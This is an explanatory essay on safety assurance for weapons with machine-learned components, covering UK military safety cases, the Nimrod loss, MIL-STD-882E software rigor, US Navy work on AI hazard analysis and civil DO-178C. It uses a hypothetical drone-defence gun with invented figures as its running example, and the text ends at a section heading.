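# Design-time safety and in-use safe operation of weapons with learning components

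## The difference between a safe design and safe operation

System safety is the branch of engineering that identifies how a machine could accidentally hurt people or damage property, and tries to reduce the risk. Because weapons are meant to do harm, system safety for weapons deals with unintended harm. A *mishap* is an unplanned event that causes death, injury, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. A *hazard* is a condition that could lead to a mishap. A shell exploding in storage is a mishap, and so is an *unintended engagement*, the use of force against people or objects that the commander or operator did not intend to attack.

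Whether a weapon is safe depends on two judgments, which different people make at different times. *Design-time safety* is the judgment, before release, that the weapon as built has acceptable risk within stated conditions of use. Engineers make the case for it using analyses, simulations and test reports, and an approving official accepts or rejects it. *In-use safe operation* lasts for as long as a unit has the weapon. Commanders, operators and maintainers keep the weapon within the stated conditions through procedures, training, supervision and maintenance. They rely on evidence that quickly goes out of date, such as who has trained on the weapon and how recently, what condition it is in, and whether the crew actually follows the procedures. An untrained crew can kill the wrong people with a well-designed weapon, and even a careful crew cannot make up for some design faults.

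Both judgments get harder when the weapon contains a *learned component*, a part whose behavior engineers fit to data instead of writing it out as rules. An algorithm adjusts the component's parameters (its internal numbers) until the outputs match the labels in the *training data*, for instance thousands of labeled images, well enough. Engineers hold back other examples as *test data* to estimate how the component will do on new cases. A *frozen model* keeps the same parameters after release unless someone installs a new version. With *learning in service*, the fielded weapon changes its own parameters. The safety evidence holds only for a particular *operating envelope*, meaning the environments, targets, settings and tasks it covers.

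Regulators have so far preferred models that do not change in use. The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, recommends in *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) that early uses of machine learning in aircraft keep the model fixed and confine it to a defined "operational design domain", roughly an operating envelope. It expects "significant certification challenges" from systems that adapt in use. It also considers testing an AI component in every foreseeable operating condition infeasible, though it thinks the same of complex conventional software.

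### Two claims in one safety case

British military aviation rules require both judgments. Under the Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1205*, the people responsible for an aircraft on the UK military register must show that it is "safe to operate and operated safely" for a given use in a given environment. They do so through a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for that use and environment. Some categories of drone are exempt from the regulation.

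The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* ties "safe to operate" to airworthiness, the technical condition of the aircraft, and "operated safely" to how and where people fly it. In the manual's worked example of operating safely, the main claim is that aircrew are competent. It rests on three smaller claims: that they hold the right qualifications, that they have practiced recently enough, and that someone checks them periodically. Training units fly unqualified people, so the first of these claims is that everyone either holds the qualification or is learning under a qualified instructor. The evidence can include logbooks, check-flight reports, a squadron's tracking tool for recent practice, and the annual allocation of flying hours. If that allocation is too small for crews to keep up their minimum practice, the competence claim fails even if the aircraft has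 not changed.

During development, the safety case belongs to the senior responsible owner, who is accountable for delivering the program. The operating duty holder, who answers for the risk to life in service, must take it over before in-service flying puts anyone at risk. The case has only one owner at a time. The duty holder reviews it at least once every 12 months and whenever a new duty holder takes the post. Each case covers a particular use as well as an aircraft type, so two organizations that fly the same type in different ways each need their own. A test unit also needs one, because it may fly equipment whose safety assessment is incomplete.

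In commercial aviation, the manufacturer, the maintenance organization and the airline each argue that their own part is safe. The Military Aviation Authority accepts that this works because commercial flying takes place in a stable and well-understood setting. It considers military flying too varied from one task to the next for separate arguments to be enough, so a military duty holder needs a single argument that covers the aircraft, the people and the surroundings together.

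The timing of a safety case also matters. In *Implementation of improved Air System Safety Case Regulation*, a February 2019 article about a rewrite of the rule, the Military Aviation Authority complained that safety cases remained centered on equipment and often began after engineers had finished the design. A problem discovered that late leaves poor choices: an expensive redesign, a restriction on use, or what Tim Kelly of the University of York named the "apologetic safety case", in which the writers make the best argument they can from the existing evidence. Under the rewritten rule, the safety case starts at the concept stage, while operators can still influence the design.

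### Why the Nimrod inquiry brought operators in

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, led the independent inquiry, and his report, *The Nimrod Review*, was published in October 2009.

In *Zen and Safety Cases*, Haddon-Cave (2017) described the loss as "a pure tech failure", with fuel leaking onto hot pipes in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach. The phrase can mislead because, by the Military Aviation Authority's account of the findings, it is at least as likely as not that no component failed. Fuel probably overflowed through a blow-off valve during refueling, as the valve was meant to allow, then re-entered the fuselage further aft and reached a hot-air duct that was also working normally. An earlier board of inquiry had thought a leaking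 fuel coupling equally likely. The fault lay in the design, and the crew flew the aircraft and handled the emergency correctly.

The Nimrod's safety case, complete by 2005, should have caught the danger. Crews routinely used the duct throughout flight to supply an extra air-conditioning system, but the safety case stated that it carried hot air only during engine start. It also listed a fire detection and suppression system in the affected zone, which had neither. It put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, although there had been about 30 such leaks in 1988 alone. Haddon-Cave traced these failures to an assumption that a fleet with 30 years of flying behind it was "safe anyway", which turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise.

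The error about the duct shows most clearly why operators should be involved in the process. An engineer could not have learned from drawings how often crews opened that duct, but anyone who flew the aircraft could have corrected the sentence on reading it. Maintainers would have recognized that the leak rate was far too optimistic. But operators at RAF Kinloss did not know that the safety case existed, and only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton, gave full access to it. The nonexistent fire suppression system is a different sort of mistake, because a look inside the aircraft would have exposed it. Lack of operator input was one of twelve general shortcomings that Haddon-Cave found in safety cases, and correcting it alone would not have made this safety case good.

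A second argument for involving operators concerned responsibility more than knowledge. After an explosion and fires destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988 and killed 167 people, Lord Cullen's inquiry concluded that the people a failure would directly affect should organize safety. Haddon-Cave likewise wanted named individuals within the military chain of command to be accountable for it. The present rule reflects both arguments. The duty holder owns the safety case in service, and current or intended operators and maintainers should influence the safety requirements and the description of use from the start. Where a technology is so new that nobody has operated it, the Military Aviation Authority wants a group of suitably qualified and experienced people to stand in for the operators and maintainers. Weapons with learned components will often fall under that provision, and such a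 group is a weaker check than a crew with ten years' experience of the machine.

### The American precepts

The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), an update of a 2007 guide, sets out broad safety objectives, called precepts, and groups them by the activity they govern. Nine *programmatic* precepts cover program management, twelve *operational* precepts cover use of the system, and fifteen *design* precepts cover its engineering. The precepts do not prescribe particular solutions. A program may depart from one if it records its engineering reasons and the official with authority to accept the risk approves. The guide supplements MIL-STD-882E, the Department's general standard for system safety, which also sets the level of rigor, the depth of analysis and testing that a piece of software needs.

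The three lists depend on each other. The Department wants operators to be able to abort a mission where feasible, which requires engineers to have built an abort function that brings the system to a safe state. Sorting the advice this way lets each group see its own duties. The Department also urges readers to consider the guide as a whole, and it wants operators to learn the system's capabilities and limitations. But none of the 36 precepts calls for a single argument that connects design to use, or for one person responsible for that argument. In principle, a program could work through all three lists while its engineers and operators had different ideas of how the weapon would be used.

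The guide describes a system's design in terms of *states* and its operation in terms of *modes*. A state is a condition in which the system can exist, and the system is in only one at a time. Modes include maintenance, training, transit and execution. Each combination of modes maps to a set of states, which may be all safe, all unsafe or a mixture. A state is safe if its risk is acceptable for the mode and the environment. The Department's example is "weapons armed", which is unsafe during logistics and pre-deployment but safe while engaging a target, "except to the enemy". Safety analysis therefore involves working out the risk of each state in each mode.

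The guide's glossary also defines a safe state, mistakenly, as one in which the system can do no harm to humans or other entities. An armed weapon would never be safe under that definition, so the relative one is more useful.

The glossary is also unreliable on *verification* and *validation*, which the US Department of Defense defines in a way that comes close to swapping them. In common engineering usage, verification is checking that a product meets its written requirements, and validation is checking that it does what its users need in the place where they will use it. A weapon can pass verification and fail validation if the requirements themselves were wrong. Learning makes both checks harder. The Department observes that there may be no software specification to verify for a function that a machine learns from experience. A machine that keeps learning may also create new states, or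 even new modes, so the analyst no longer has a fixed list to work through. The Department's rule is therefore that a system should not act on newly learned behavior affecting safety until someone has validated it.

### A gun that defends a base

This section uses a hypothetical weapon as an example, and all figures for it are invented. A fixed 30-millimeter gun at the edge of a military base defends the base against small drones at ranges up to 2 kilometers. Helicopters, light aircraft and many birds use the same airspace. Radar and a camera track each moving object, and a learned classifier uses their data to score the object for each of three labels: drone, crewed aircraft and bird. The classifier is a frozen model that engineers trained on 40,000 labeled recordings, holding back another 6,000 as test data.

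The rest of the gun is conventional. Mechanical stops prevent the barrel from pointing at the control tower or the fuel store. A key switch connects the firing circuit, and the gun then fires only when signals from the fire-control computer and the operator's trigger arrive together. The computer sends its signal only if the drone score is above 0.95. The operator, a trained soldier at a console, sees the camera picture, the label and the score, and has about six seconds to consent or refuse.

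The main hazard is that the gun fires on a crewed aircraft. RA 1205 would not apply, since it governs military aircraft and the ground systems vital to their safe operation, but its two-part claim suits the gun well enough. So does the analysis by state and mode:

| State of the gun (hypothetical) | Maintenance mode | Watch mode, tracking only | Engagement mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unloaded | Safe | Safe | Safe, though useless against drones |
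| Loaded, firing circuit disconnected | Unsafe: technicians work near the barrel | Safe | Safe |
| Loaded, firing circuit connected | Unsafe | Unsafe: a stray signal could fire the gun for no military purpose | Safe only within the operating envelope |

The interlocks keep the gun out of the unsafe cells, and engineers know how to verify a switch or a mechanical stop. The bottom right cell is difficult because a loaded gun with its circuit connected and a track labeled "drone" is in the same state whether the object is a drone or a helicopter. Whether that state is safe depends on what the object actually is, and the gun has only the classifier to identify it. The only other check is the operator's six-second look at the camera picture.

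### Three ways to fire on a crewed aircraft

Suppose the training data contain thousands of recordings of helicopters but hardly any of ultralights, which are slow aircraft that carry one or two people, and the released operating envelope still includes all light aircraft. With every stated condition met, the classifier gives a distant ultralight a drone score of 0.97. The operator sees a small dark shape and a high-confidence drone label, follows the procedure, and approves the shot. This is a design failure because the claim of acceptable risk within the stated conditions was already false at release, and the crew had no reason to suspect it. The base could order operators to call the control tower before every shot, but six seconds is too short for a call.

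In another version, the classifier is sound within its envelope, which requires visibility of at least 3 kilometers. The manual gives that limit and the operators have trained on it. But drones attacked the base last night, so when fog comes in, the commander keeps the gun in engagement mode. The classifier mistakes a helicopter for a drone, the operator can see very little, and the gun fires. This is an operating failure, because the designers never claimed that the gun was safe in fog and they told the base about the limit. Calling it an operating failure identifies the condition that the commander broke, but the designers still had to think about fog, and a visibility sensor could have blocked the shot. The Military Aviation Authority notes in its manual that operating procedures may have to contain a hazard that comes from the design, that design features may have to contain human error,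 and that experience shows people often miss these dependencies.

The last case involves transponders, the radio devices aircraft use to answer radar signals and identify themselves. The classifier uses the transponder reply as one of its inputs. The engineers made their recordings near a civil airport, where every crewed aircraft had its transponder on, so in training the classifier learned to treat the lack of a reply as strong evidence for "drone". The test data came from the same airport, so the test scores look excellent. At the base, helicopter crews returning from missions keep their transponders off until they land. The gun's operators have known about this practice for years, but the engineers have never heard of it, and the gun's manual does not mention transponders. When a helicopter returns with its transponder off, the classifier labels it a drone.

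Nobody broke a rule. The engineers tested the gun for the use they had in mind, and the crew stayed within every limit they had been given. The failure arose because the base never learned of an assumption the designers had made about how the gun would be used. Similarly, the Nimrod's safety case rested on a belief about the hot-air duct that any crew member could have corrected.

The gun's error is harder to catch than the Nimrod's. The mistake about the Nimrod's duct was written in plain English in a document, and an operator could have objected to it if anyone had shown him the page. If programmers had written the gun's classifier as rules, a reviewer could likewise have questioned a line of code about transponders. With a learned component, the assumption may not be written down anywhere, because it came from the recordings, and the engineers may not know that they made it. The US Department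 of Defense similarly warns in its guide that users may not know what biases a component has learned, and that testing may miss them because the testers do not know of them either. Operators who review the gun's safety case could catch the error only if someone had written down how the engineers collected their data, in enough detail for a helicopter pilot to notice that every transponder was on.

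## Identifying hazards and setting how much evidence the software needs

American weapons programs find and rate hazards by the method in the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012). A program writes down its approach, identifies hazards, assesses the risk of each, looks for ways to reduce it, puts them in place and checks that they work. The responsible official then accepts the remaining risk, and the program keeps the record up to date while the weapon is in service. Software goes through an additional procedure that sets its level of rigor. Most of the trouble with learned components arises in this procedure, which depends on the earlier steps.

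### Finding the hazards

Analysts look for hazards in the hardware, the software, the interfaces (including those with people), the intended use and the environment. The Department of Defense also wants them to draw on mishap records, experience with similar systems, and what the users know and can do. How much analysis they do depends partly on the contract. If it invokes MIL-STD-882E without naming specific tasks, only the standard's definitions and general requirements bind the contractor. *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), a guide by the Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities, therefore lists the analyses a buyer should write into the contract.

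One of these, functional hazard analysis, suits learned components well. Engineers break the system into functions, ask what would happen if each one failed, and rate how bad that would be. They then trace each function that affects safety to the software that performs it. In the hypothetical gun, the function that labels a track could fail by calling a crewed aircraft a drone, calling a drone a bird, or giving the right label too late. The first failure could kill a helicopter crew, and the other two could let a drone hit the base.

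Writing that list does not require knowing how the classifier works, so using a learned classifier causes little difficulty at this stage. But the list does not include the reasons a helicopter might look like a drone, so analysts would not find the transponder problem from it.

### Rating severity and probability

A mishap belongs in the most severe category for which it meets any one of the criteria:

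| Severity | Death or injury | Environmental impact | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant, irreversible | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in the hospital | Significant, reversible | $1 million to under $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one workday | Moderate, reversible | $100,000 to under $1 million |
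| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no workdays | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

The analyst then estimates how likely the mishap is, preferably from representative data and otherwise from verbal descriptions. Severity and probability together give the risk level:

| Probability over the life of one item | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: likely to occur often | High | High | Serious | Medium |
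| Probable: will occur several times | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: likely to occur sometime | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: unlikely, but possible | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: so unlikely that it may never occur | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth level, "eliminated", is for hazards that can no longer occur. The Department of Defense does not let a program claim this level because of training, warnings or protective equipment. The gun's main hazard, firing on a crewed aircraft, is catastrophic, so its risk stays at Medium or above unless the hazard is eliminated.

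The standard describes each probability level both for a single item and for a whole fleet, and the two descriptions can give very different impressions of the risk. Suppose one gun has a 1 in 2,000 chance (an invented figure) of hitting a crewed aircraft during the gun's service life. For the unit that owns it, the mishap is remote. An army with 200 such guns has about a 1 in 10 chance of at least one mishap, if the guns fail independently. But the guns all run the same frozen model, so if one misidentifies an aircraft, others probably will too, and one gap in the training data could cause several mishaps.

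### Choosing controls in order

Programs must consider ways to reduce a risk in a fixed order, starting with the most effective. The best option is a design without the hazard. If the base caught drones in nets, for instance, no shell could hit a helicopter. If that is not feasible, engineers should alter the design to make the mishap less likely or less severe, perhaps by using shells that burst harmlessly beyond 1 kilometer. The third option is an engineered feature that interrupts the mishap, such as an extra mechanical stop that keeps the barrel away from the helicopters' approach lane. The fourth is a warning device, such as an alarm that sounds at the console whenever the control tower expects a flight.

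Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last in this order. For catastrophic and critical hazards, the Department of Defense wants programs to avoid relying on these alone. The operator's six-second look at the camera picture ranks near the bottom because it works only if a trained person notices something in time.

### From control to level of rigor

The Department of Defense considers severity and probability insufficient for assessing software risk, because the probability that a software function will fail is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be calculated from past failures. The standard replaces probability with the amount of control the software has over the hardware. A learned classifier is in one respect easier to measure than ordinary software, because engineers can run the 6,000 test recordings through it and count the errors. However, the standard does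 not use that count to set the level of rigor.

An analyst first places each software function in one of five control categories:

| Control category | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware that affects safety, with no possibility of a planned, safe intervention to prevent a mishap |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene, or displays information that requires an operator to take a set action at once |
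| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a "control entity" must complete, or supplies safety-critical information for critical decisions, with redundant and independent protection against each hazardous condition |
| 4. Influential | Supplies safety-related information for an operator's decisions, though the operator need not act to avoid a mishap |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls such hardware nor supplies information that affects safety |

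The category and the severity of the possible mishap then give a software criticality index from 1 to 5:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A lower index means more work. Despite its resemblance to the risk matrix, this one does not measure risk. It sets the minimum tasks for finding out how the software contributes to risk:

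| Index | Minimum tasks | Risk to record if the tasks are incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analyze requirements, architecture, design and code; conduct in-depth safety-specific testing | High |
| 2 | Analyze requirements, architecture and design; conduct in-depth safety-specific testing | Serious |
| 3 | Analyze requirements and architecture; conduct in-depth safety-specific testing | Medium |
| 4 | Conduct safety-specific testing | Low |
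| 5 | None, once safety engineers have assessed the software as having no effect on safety | None |

A weapon program can proceed with evidence missing. If it has not finished the tasks for index 1, its manager must either fund them or prepare a formal case for accepting a High risk.

The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities expand these brief descriptions into a table of detailed tasks. A program may tailor that table if the buyer and the developer both approve the result. This lets a program add tasks for learned components that the standard lacks, but it also lets the two parties drop tasks they find inconvenient.

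### The same classifier, rated twice

Suppose the base first uses the gun's classifier only for advice. The label and score appear on the operator's console, but the fire-control computer does not use them. The console also shows the control tower's list of expected flights and the picture from a second camera, neither of which the classifier uses. The gun fires only if the operator pulls the trigger. The classifier supplies safety-critical information for a critical decision, and the operator has independent ways to catch a wrong label, so an analyst could reasonably choose category 3. For a catastrophic hazard, the index is then 2, and the engineers do not have to analyze the code.

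Category 4 is a doubtful fit for the classifier, although a program short of time might argue for it on the grounds that the classifier only influences a person. The category covers "safety-related" information, a term the Department of Defense reserves for marginal and negligible mishaps. The matrix nevertheless gives an index of 3 for category 4 and a catastrophic hazard. Because the matrix conflicts with the definitions here, it is safer to follow the definitions.

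After a night of drone attacks, the commander asks for a gun that responds faster. The fire-control computer now fires six seconds after the classifier labels an object a drone, unless the operator presses a veto button, so the classifier now controls the gun. The classifier belongs in software control category 2 if six seconds are long enough for an operator to recognize an aircraft and stop the shot, and in category 1 if they are not. The software criticality index is 1 in both cases, so the engineers must add an analysis of the code. If they cannot complete it, they must record the risk as High instead of Serious.

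The classifier and its test scores are unchanged, but a decision about use now requires more evidence about the design. The people who must supply it may have finished their work years ago. A commander who treated the veto arrangement as just another setting would be using the gun without that evidence.

The ratings also show that an operator on the trigger does not by himself justify a less demanding index. If the advisory arrangement lost the flight list and the second camera, the operator would still make every decision to fire, but he would have only the classifier's label and a glance at the camera that feeds it. Category 3 calls for redundant, independent protection, which the gun would no longer have, so a careful analyst would move the classifier to category 2, with an index of 1. For a catastrophic hazard, the index is the same whether or not the operator has time for a veto, even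 though that time greatly affects the risk to a helicopter crew.

### Why the tasks do not fit a learned component

The tasks in the standard give confidence that software will perform as specified, but a learned function may have no detailed specification. For example, the gun's requirements can state that it must not label a crewed aircraft a drone, but nobody can turn that into exact rules about radar returns and pixels, which is why the program needed machine learning.

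The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities expect engineers to trace each safety requirement through the design to its implementation. For an ordinary interlock, the trace ends at a few lines of code that a reviewer can check, but for the classifier it ends at the whole set of parameters, and reading those would not help a reviewer much. The standard counts computer data as well as instructions as software, so a contractor cannot avoid the tasks by calling the parameter file "just data".

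Reading the code is not much better. *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021) describes the usual methods for an index of 1. They include modified condition/decision coverage, which civil aviation also uses for its most critical software. It requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program allows the gun to fire only if the key switch is on, the computer has sent its signal and the operator has pulled the trigger. Four tests are enough: one with all three conditions true, and three with a different condition false each time. If the programmer forgot to check the key switch, the program would fail the test in which only that switch is off.

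The classifier's code consists mostly of multiplication and addition, with few decisions to cover. A single recording of a sparrow might run nearly every line, so the reviewer would learn nothing about ultralights from a perfect coverage score. Testing every possible input would work in theory, at least for some designs, but Nagy and Sivapragasam consider the computing time almost prohibitive even for small systems. They conclude that a program probably could not complete the tasks required for an index of 1 on a machine-learned function.

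Nagy and Sivapragasam also ask what an analysis of architecture or design means when even the developer has a limited understanding of how a neural network works. An engineer can review the number of layers in a network and how data flow between them, but this reveals little about which aircraft it will mistake for drones. An index of 2 removes code analysis, the task that fits worst, but keeps others that fit badly. The US Department of Defense warned in its 2021 guide to unmanned systems that the existing rigor tasks are likely to become insufficient for autonomous functions. Safety-specific testing is the one task that carries over fairly well, so it has to provide more of the evidence than it does for ordinary software.

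### The Navy's first answer: give the software less control

The Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity, which certifies the safety of US Navy weapons, funded Nagy and Sivapragasam's work. They recommend giving learned functions less control until better analysis methods exist. For catastrophic hazards, they want every program to aim for category 3, which they treat as the safest category possible for a function that controls hardware or supplies safety-critical information. They admit that this is harder with machine learning, because the learned function is often the only part of the system that processes the data and produces a decision.

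They developed their approach on a fictional system in which two robots deliver hazardous packages to one person. A planning tool trained by machine learning sets the route, and the robots follow it by satellite navigation. Near the recipient, an image-recognition neural network takes over. Some bystanders look much like the recipient, and a delivery to the wrong person counts as a catastrophic mishap. The robots' task clearly resembles that of a guided missile, which may also fly to a set point before its seeker searches for the target.

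In *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, Nagy and Miller (2021) used the same robots to look for places where a person could step in. Their method breaks a mission into tasks and color-codes how well the machine and the human can each perform them, from green for capable to red for incapable. Analysts ask whether the person can observe what the machine is doing, predict what it will do next, and direct it. A task that only the human or only the machine can perform is a possible single point of failure. For the robots, the resulting controls include an abort command, a visual check of the recipient, manual steering, and a switch from the learned recognition method to a traditional one. Nagy and Miller acknowledge that the color ratings are subjective.

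Nagy and Miller mainly argue that adding human involvement lowers a function's criticality, after which "no code check is required", and they say this resolves the problem of evaluating critical learned functions. That is roughly what the matrix allows, provided that the person has independent information, but it overstates the effect on safety. The classifier is just as likely to mislabel a helicopter as it was before, though human involvement can improve the chance that someone catches the error. The program then needs evidence about the operator, and Nagy and Miller list several ways operators can fail, including trusting the machine too much, ignoring it and misunderstanding its recommendations.

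Nagy and Miller's list of failures is useful even if the argument is not fully convincing. It also covers faulty recommendations and attacks by an adversary, and it gives 31 root causes, from mislabeled training data to operators who cannot keep up. Two of the gun's failures, a lack of rare examples (the ultralights) and unrepresentative data (the transponders), appear there almost word for word. Nagy and Miller count at least 465 combinations of root cause and weapon function for safety staff to assess. This assumes 15 functions, but their table has only 13, which would give 403.

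In one example, a ship's crew downloads new training data for a weapon over a poor connection, which drops several times. The checks that should detect a bad download also fail, and the crew believes the update succeeded. This hazard has nothing to do with how well the model learned, and analysts would not find it by any analysis of the original model.

### New tasks for data and models

Nagy went on to write rigor tasks specifically for machine learning. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) summarizes them as 14 tasks across five stages: requirements, architecture, algorithm design, algorithm code, and testing. Each task consists of questions and considerations that help developers judge whether the function is safe and reliable. The number of tasks a program performs depends on how much confidence it needs. *Tips for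 CDRLs/requirements when acquiring/developing AI-enabled systems* (Nagy, 2022) applies between four and nine of the tasks at any one stage and puts the first nine into an "Artificial Intelligence Development Plan", which the buyer can demand under the contract and inspect before the model is finished.

Green also describes proposals to analyze the data itself as a source of hazards. Safety staff would examine the data set during the first hazard analysis and later work through the ways data can fail, much as engineers do for mechanical parts. For the gun, this is more promising than any review of code, because asking where the recordings came from could expose the transponder problem. The standard's tasks for code and design do not include this question.

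*Workforce Development* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) describes an online course at the Pentagon's Defense Acquisition University, which trains the people who buy and manage weapons. The course covers a criticality index for machine learning and the evidence that a program has completed its AI rigor tasks. A more advanced course was still in preparation in October 2024.

The talk *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) presents the Army Aviation and Missile Command's plans for certifying systems with AI, which include collecting and curating safety data. According to DSIAC, the Defense Department information center that hosted the talk, the existing process can accommodate new technology, but its techniques and criteria need to change.

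It remains uncertain how well these adaptations work. The robots in the Navy papers are fictional, so the papers can show that an analyst can fill in the tables, but not that doing so prevents accidents. A convincing test would give the same learned component to some teams using the old tasks and others using the new ones, and compare how many planted faults each team found. It would be even better to know whether the tasks should have caught the faults that later appeared in service. Until there are such results, a completed set of AI rigor tasks is evidence that developers asked sensible questions, but only weak evidence about how often the gun will mistake a helicopter for a drone.

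### The revision that has not arrived

The officials responsible for MIL-STD-882E have known about the gap for years. According to Green, Air Force Materiel Command drafted a successor, MIL-STD-882F, in January 2021. In a cover letter, the command wrote that software safety analysis had long assumed deterministic software, and called the existing guidance on machine learning and AI "woefully lacking". The draft included AI in the software assurance process and defined some contractor tasks, but its AI criticality matrix and index, which would have set the level of rigor, were unfinished.

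The Department then considered whether to keep its own standard, since federal policy favors standards from outside government. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, reports that a working group identified 31 possible replacements in 2022 and found only one worth a full evaluation. The group rejected it that December, partly because it had no mandatory risk matrix and its language did not bind contractors. In March 2023, senior standards officials asked the group to consult standards bodies more widely and to list the gaps in MIL-STD-882E.

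A revised text, Change 1, came out on 27 September 2023. It added civilian harm to the standard and made minor edits, and Hales lists no changes concerning AI. The gap analysis took longer than the two or three months the group had expected. In October 2024, DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that the analysis had found 62 gaps, but did not name them. They wrote that MIL-STD-882F would go ahead only if the working group recommended a revision and a standards council approved it. The Air Force would then prepare it in increments, with MIL-STD-882G to follow.

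MIL-STD-882F does not appear to have come out since. In June 2026, the entry for *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) in the GlobalSpec standards catalog still described that version as active and the most current. The Department of the Air Force's safety supplement of 1 May 2026, *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), still refers to MIL-STD-882E. A program that buys a weapon like the gun therefore has to choose its own additional tasks for the learned component and persuade the developer to accept them in the contract.

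## Assuring a learned component before release

Civil aviation has one of the most thorough methods for showing that software is safe before anyone relies on it. Engineers start with what could go wrong with the whole aircraft and work down through written requirements until every line of code traces to a requirement. For a learned component, they can follow this method only partway and must supplement it with evidence about the data, the training and the finished model.

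### How aircraft makers connect a hazard to code

Two guides from SAE International, an American standards body, cover work at the aircraft and system levels. *ARP4761A* (2023) describes how to list the aircraft's functions, rate the effects of each possible failure, and work out which combinations of faults could cause it. *ARP4754B* (2023) describes how to turn the results into requirements and allocate these to systems, then to individual pieces of hardware and software. Engineers usually aim to keep a catastrophic failure on a large airliner below one occurrence per billion flight hours. They use hardware failure rates to calculate whether a design meets that target. Software does not wear out, so they instead assign each piece a *development assurance level*, the civil counterpart of the level of rigor in MIL-STD-882E.

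Software developers then follow *DO-178C* (2011), published by RTCA, another American standards body. They write high-level requirements for the software and refine them into low-level requirements, which must be detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. They also record how each requirement connects to the ones above and below it, so that a reviewer can trace a hazard to the code that controls it, or a line of code to the reason it is there.

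Testers write tests from the requirements and then measure *structural coverage*, which is how much of the code those tests ran. Code that no test reached may mean that a test or a requirement is missing, or that the program does something unintended.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Every statement, both outcomes of every decision, and proof that each condition can change its decision |
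| B | Hazardous | Every statement and both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | Every statement |
| D | Minor | None |
| E | No effect on safety | None |

A weapons program cannot match civil aviation's severity categories to military ones by name. A single death is catastrophic under MIL-STD-882E, but civil aviation engineers may rate a failure that kills a few people on a large airliner as hazardous. Shooting down a helicopter would be catastrophic on either scale, so a classifier that could cause this by itself would need level A.

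### Where the gun's classifier breaks the connection

Two pieces of software in the hypothetical gun directly affect the hazard of firing on a crewed aircraft. The fire-control computer must withhold its signal unless the drone score is above 0.95, and the classifier must not give a crewed aircraft a score that high.

The first requirement is easy to trace through to testing. A low-level requirement specifies the two numbers to compare, a programmer writes the comparison, and a reviewer reads it. A tester then tries scores of 0.94, 0.95 and 0.96. Because the code treats all scores below the limit alike, the test at 0.94 is also good evidence of how the code handles a score of 0.50.

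Suppose the high-level requirement allows the classifier to give a drone score above 0.95 to at most 1 in 10,000 crewed aircraft that come within 2 kilometers (an invented figure). Unlike ordinary software requirements, this one permits a fixed share of wrong answers, and the rate means little unless the requirement also specifies which aircraft, in what weather and at what distances. Engineers can still write down the rate and these conditions and connect them to the hazard.

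Developers applying DO-178C to a learned classifier get stuck at the low-level requirements, because nobody can write exact rules for telling a distant ultralight aircraft from a drone. DO-178C covers parameter files, but it calls for developers to check that each value is correct, and no requirement specifies what each of the classifier's learned parameters should be.

SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE set up a joint committee on the problem in 2019. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), their briefing for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lists what conventional certification relies on: engineering from written requirements, designs that others can understand and audit, and source code that traces to a function. Learning undermines all of these below the system level. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, likewise writes in *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence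 in Aviation* (2026) that developers may be unable to describe learned behavior fully by passing requirements down.

Learned components can still be tested, though less conclusively. Testers can show the classifier recordings of helicopters and count the errors, but they cannot sort the inputs into groups that the software treats alike. The classifier may label one camera frame correctly and mislabel the next, in which the helicopter has turned slightly.

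Structural coverage loses nearly all its value for a learned classifier, since almost any input runs the same few lines of arithmetic. If an engineer replaced all the parameters with random numbers, the classifier would be useless, but the same tests would still give the same coverage. Coverage is therefore no evidence that the classifier recognizes helicopters.

Researchers have tried recording which *neurons*, the network's individual calculating units, become active during testing, instead of which lines of code run. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, consider this useful for finding unusual inputs but not strictly comparable to ordinary code coverage. A few tests might switch every neuron on and off at least once, but just 100 neurons have 2¹⁰⁰ possible on-off patterns, about 10³⁰, and the network's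 label depends on both the pattern and the neurons' output values.

### From the hazard to a requirement the model can meet

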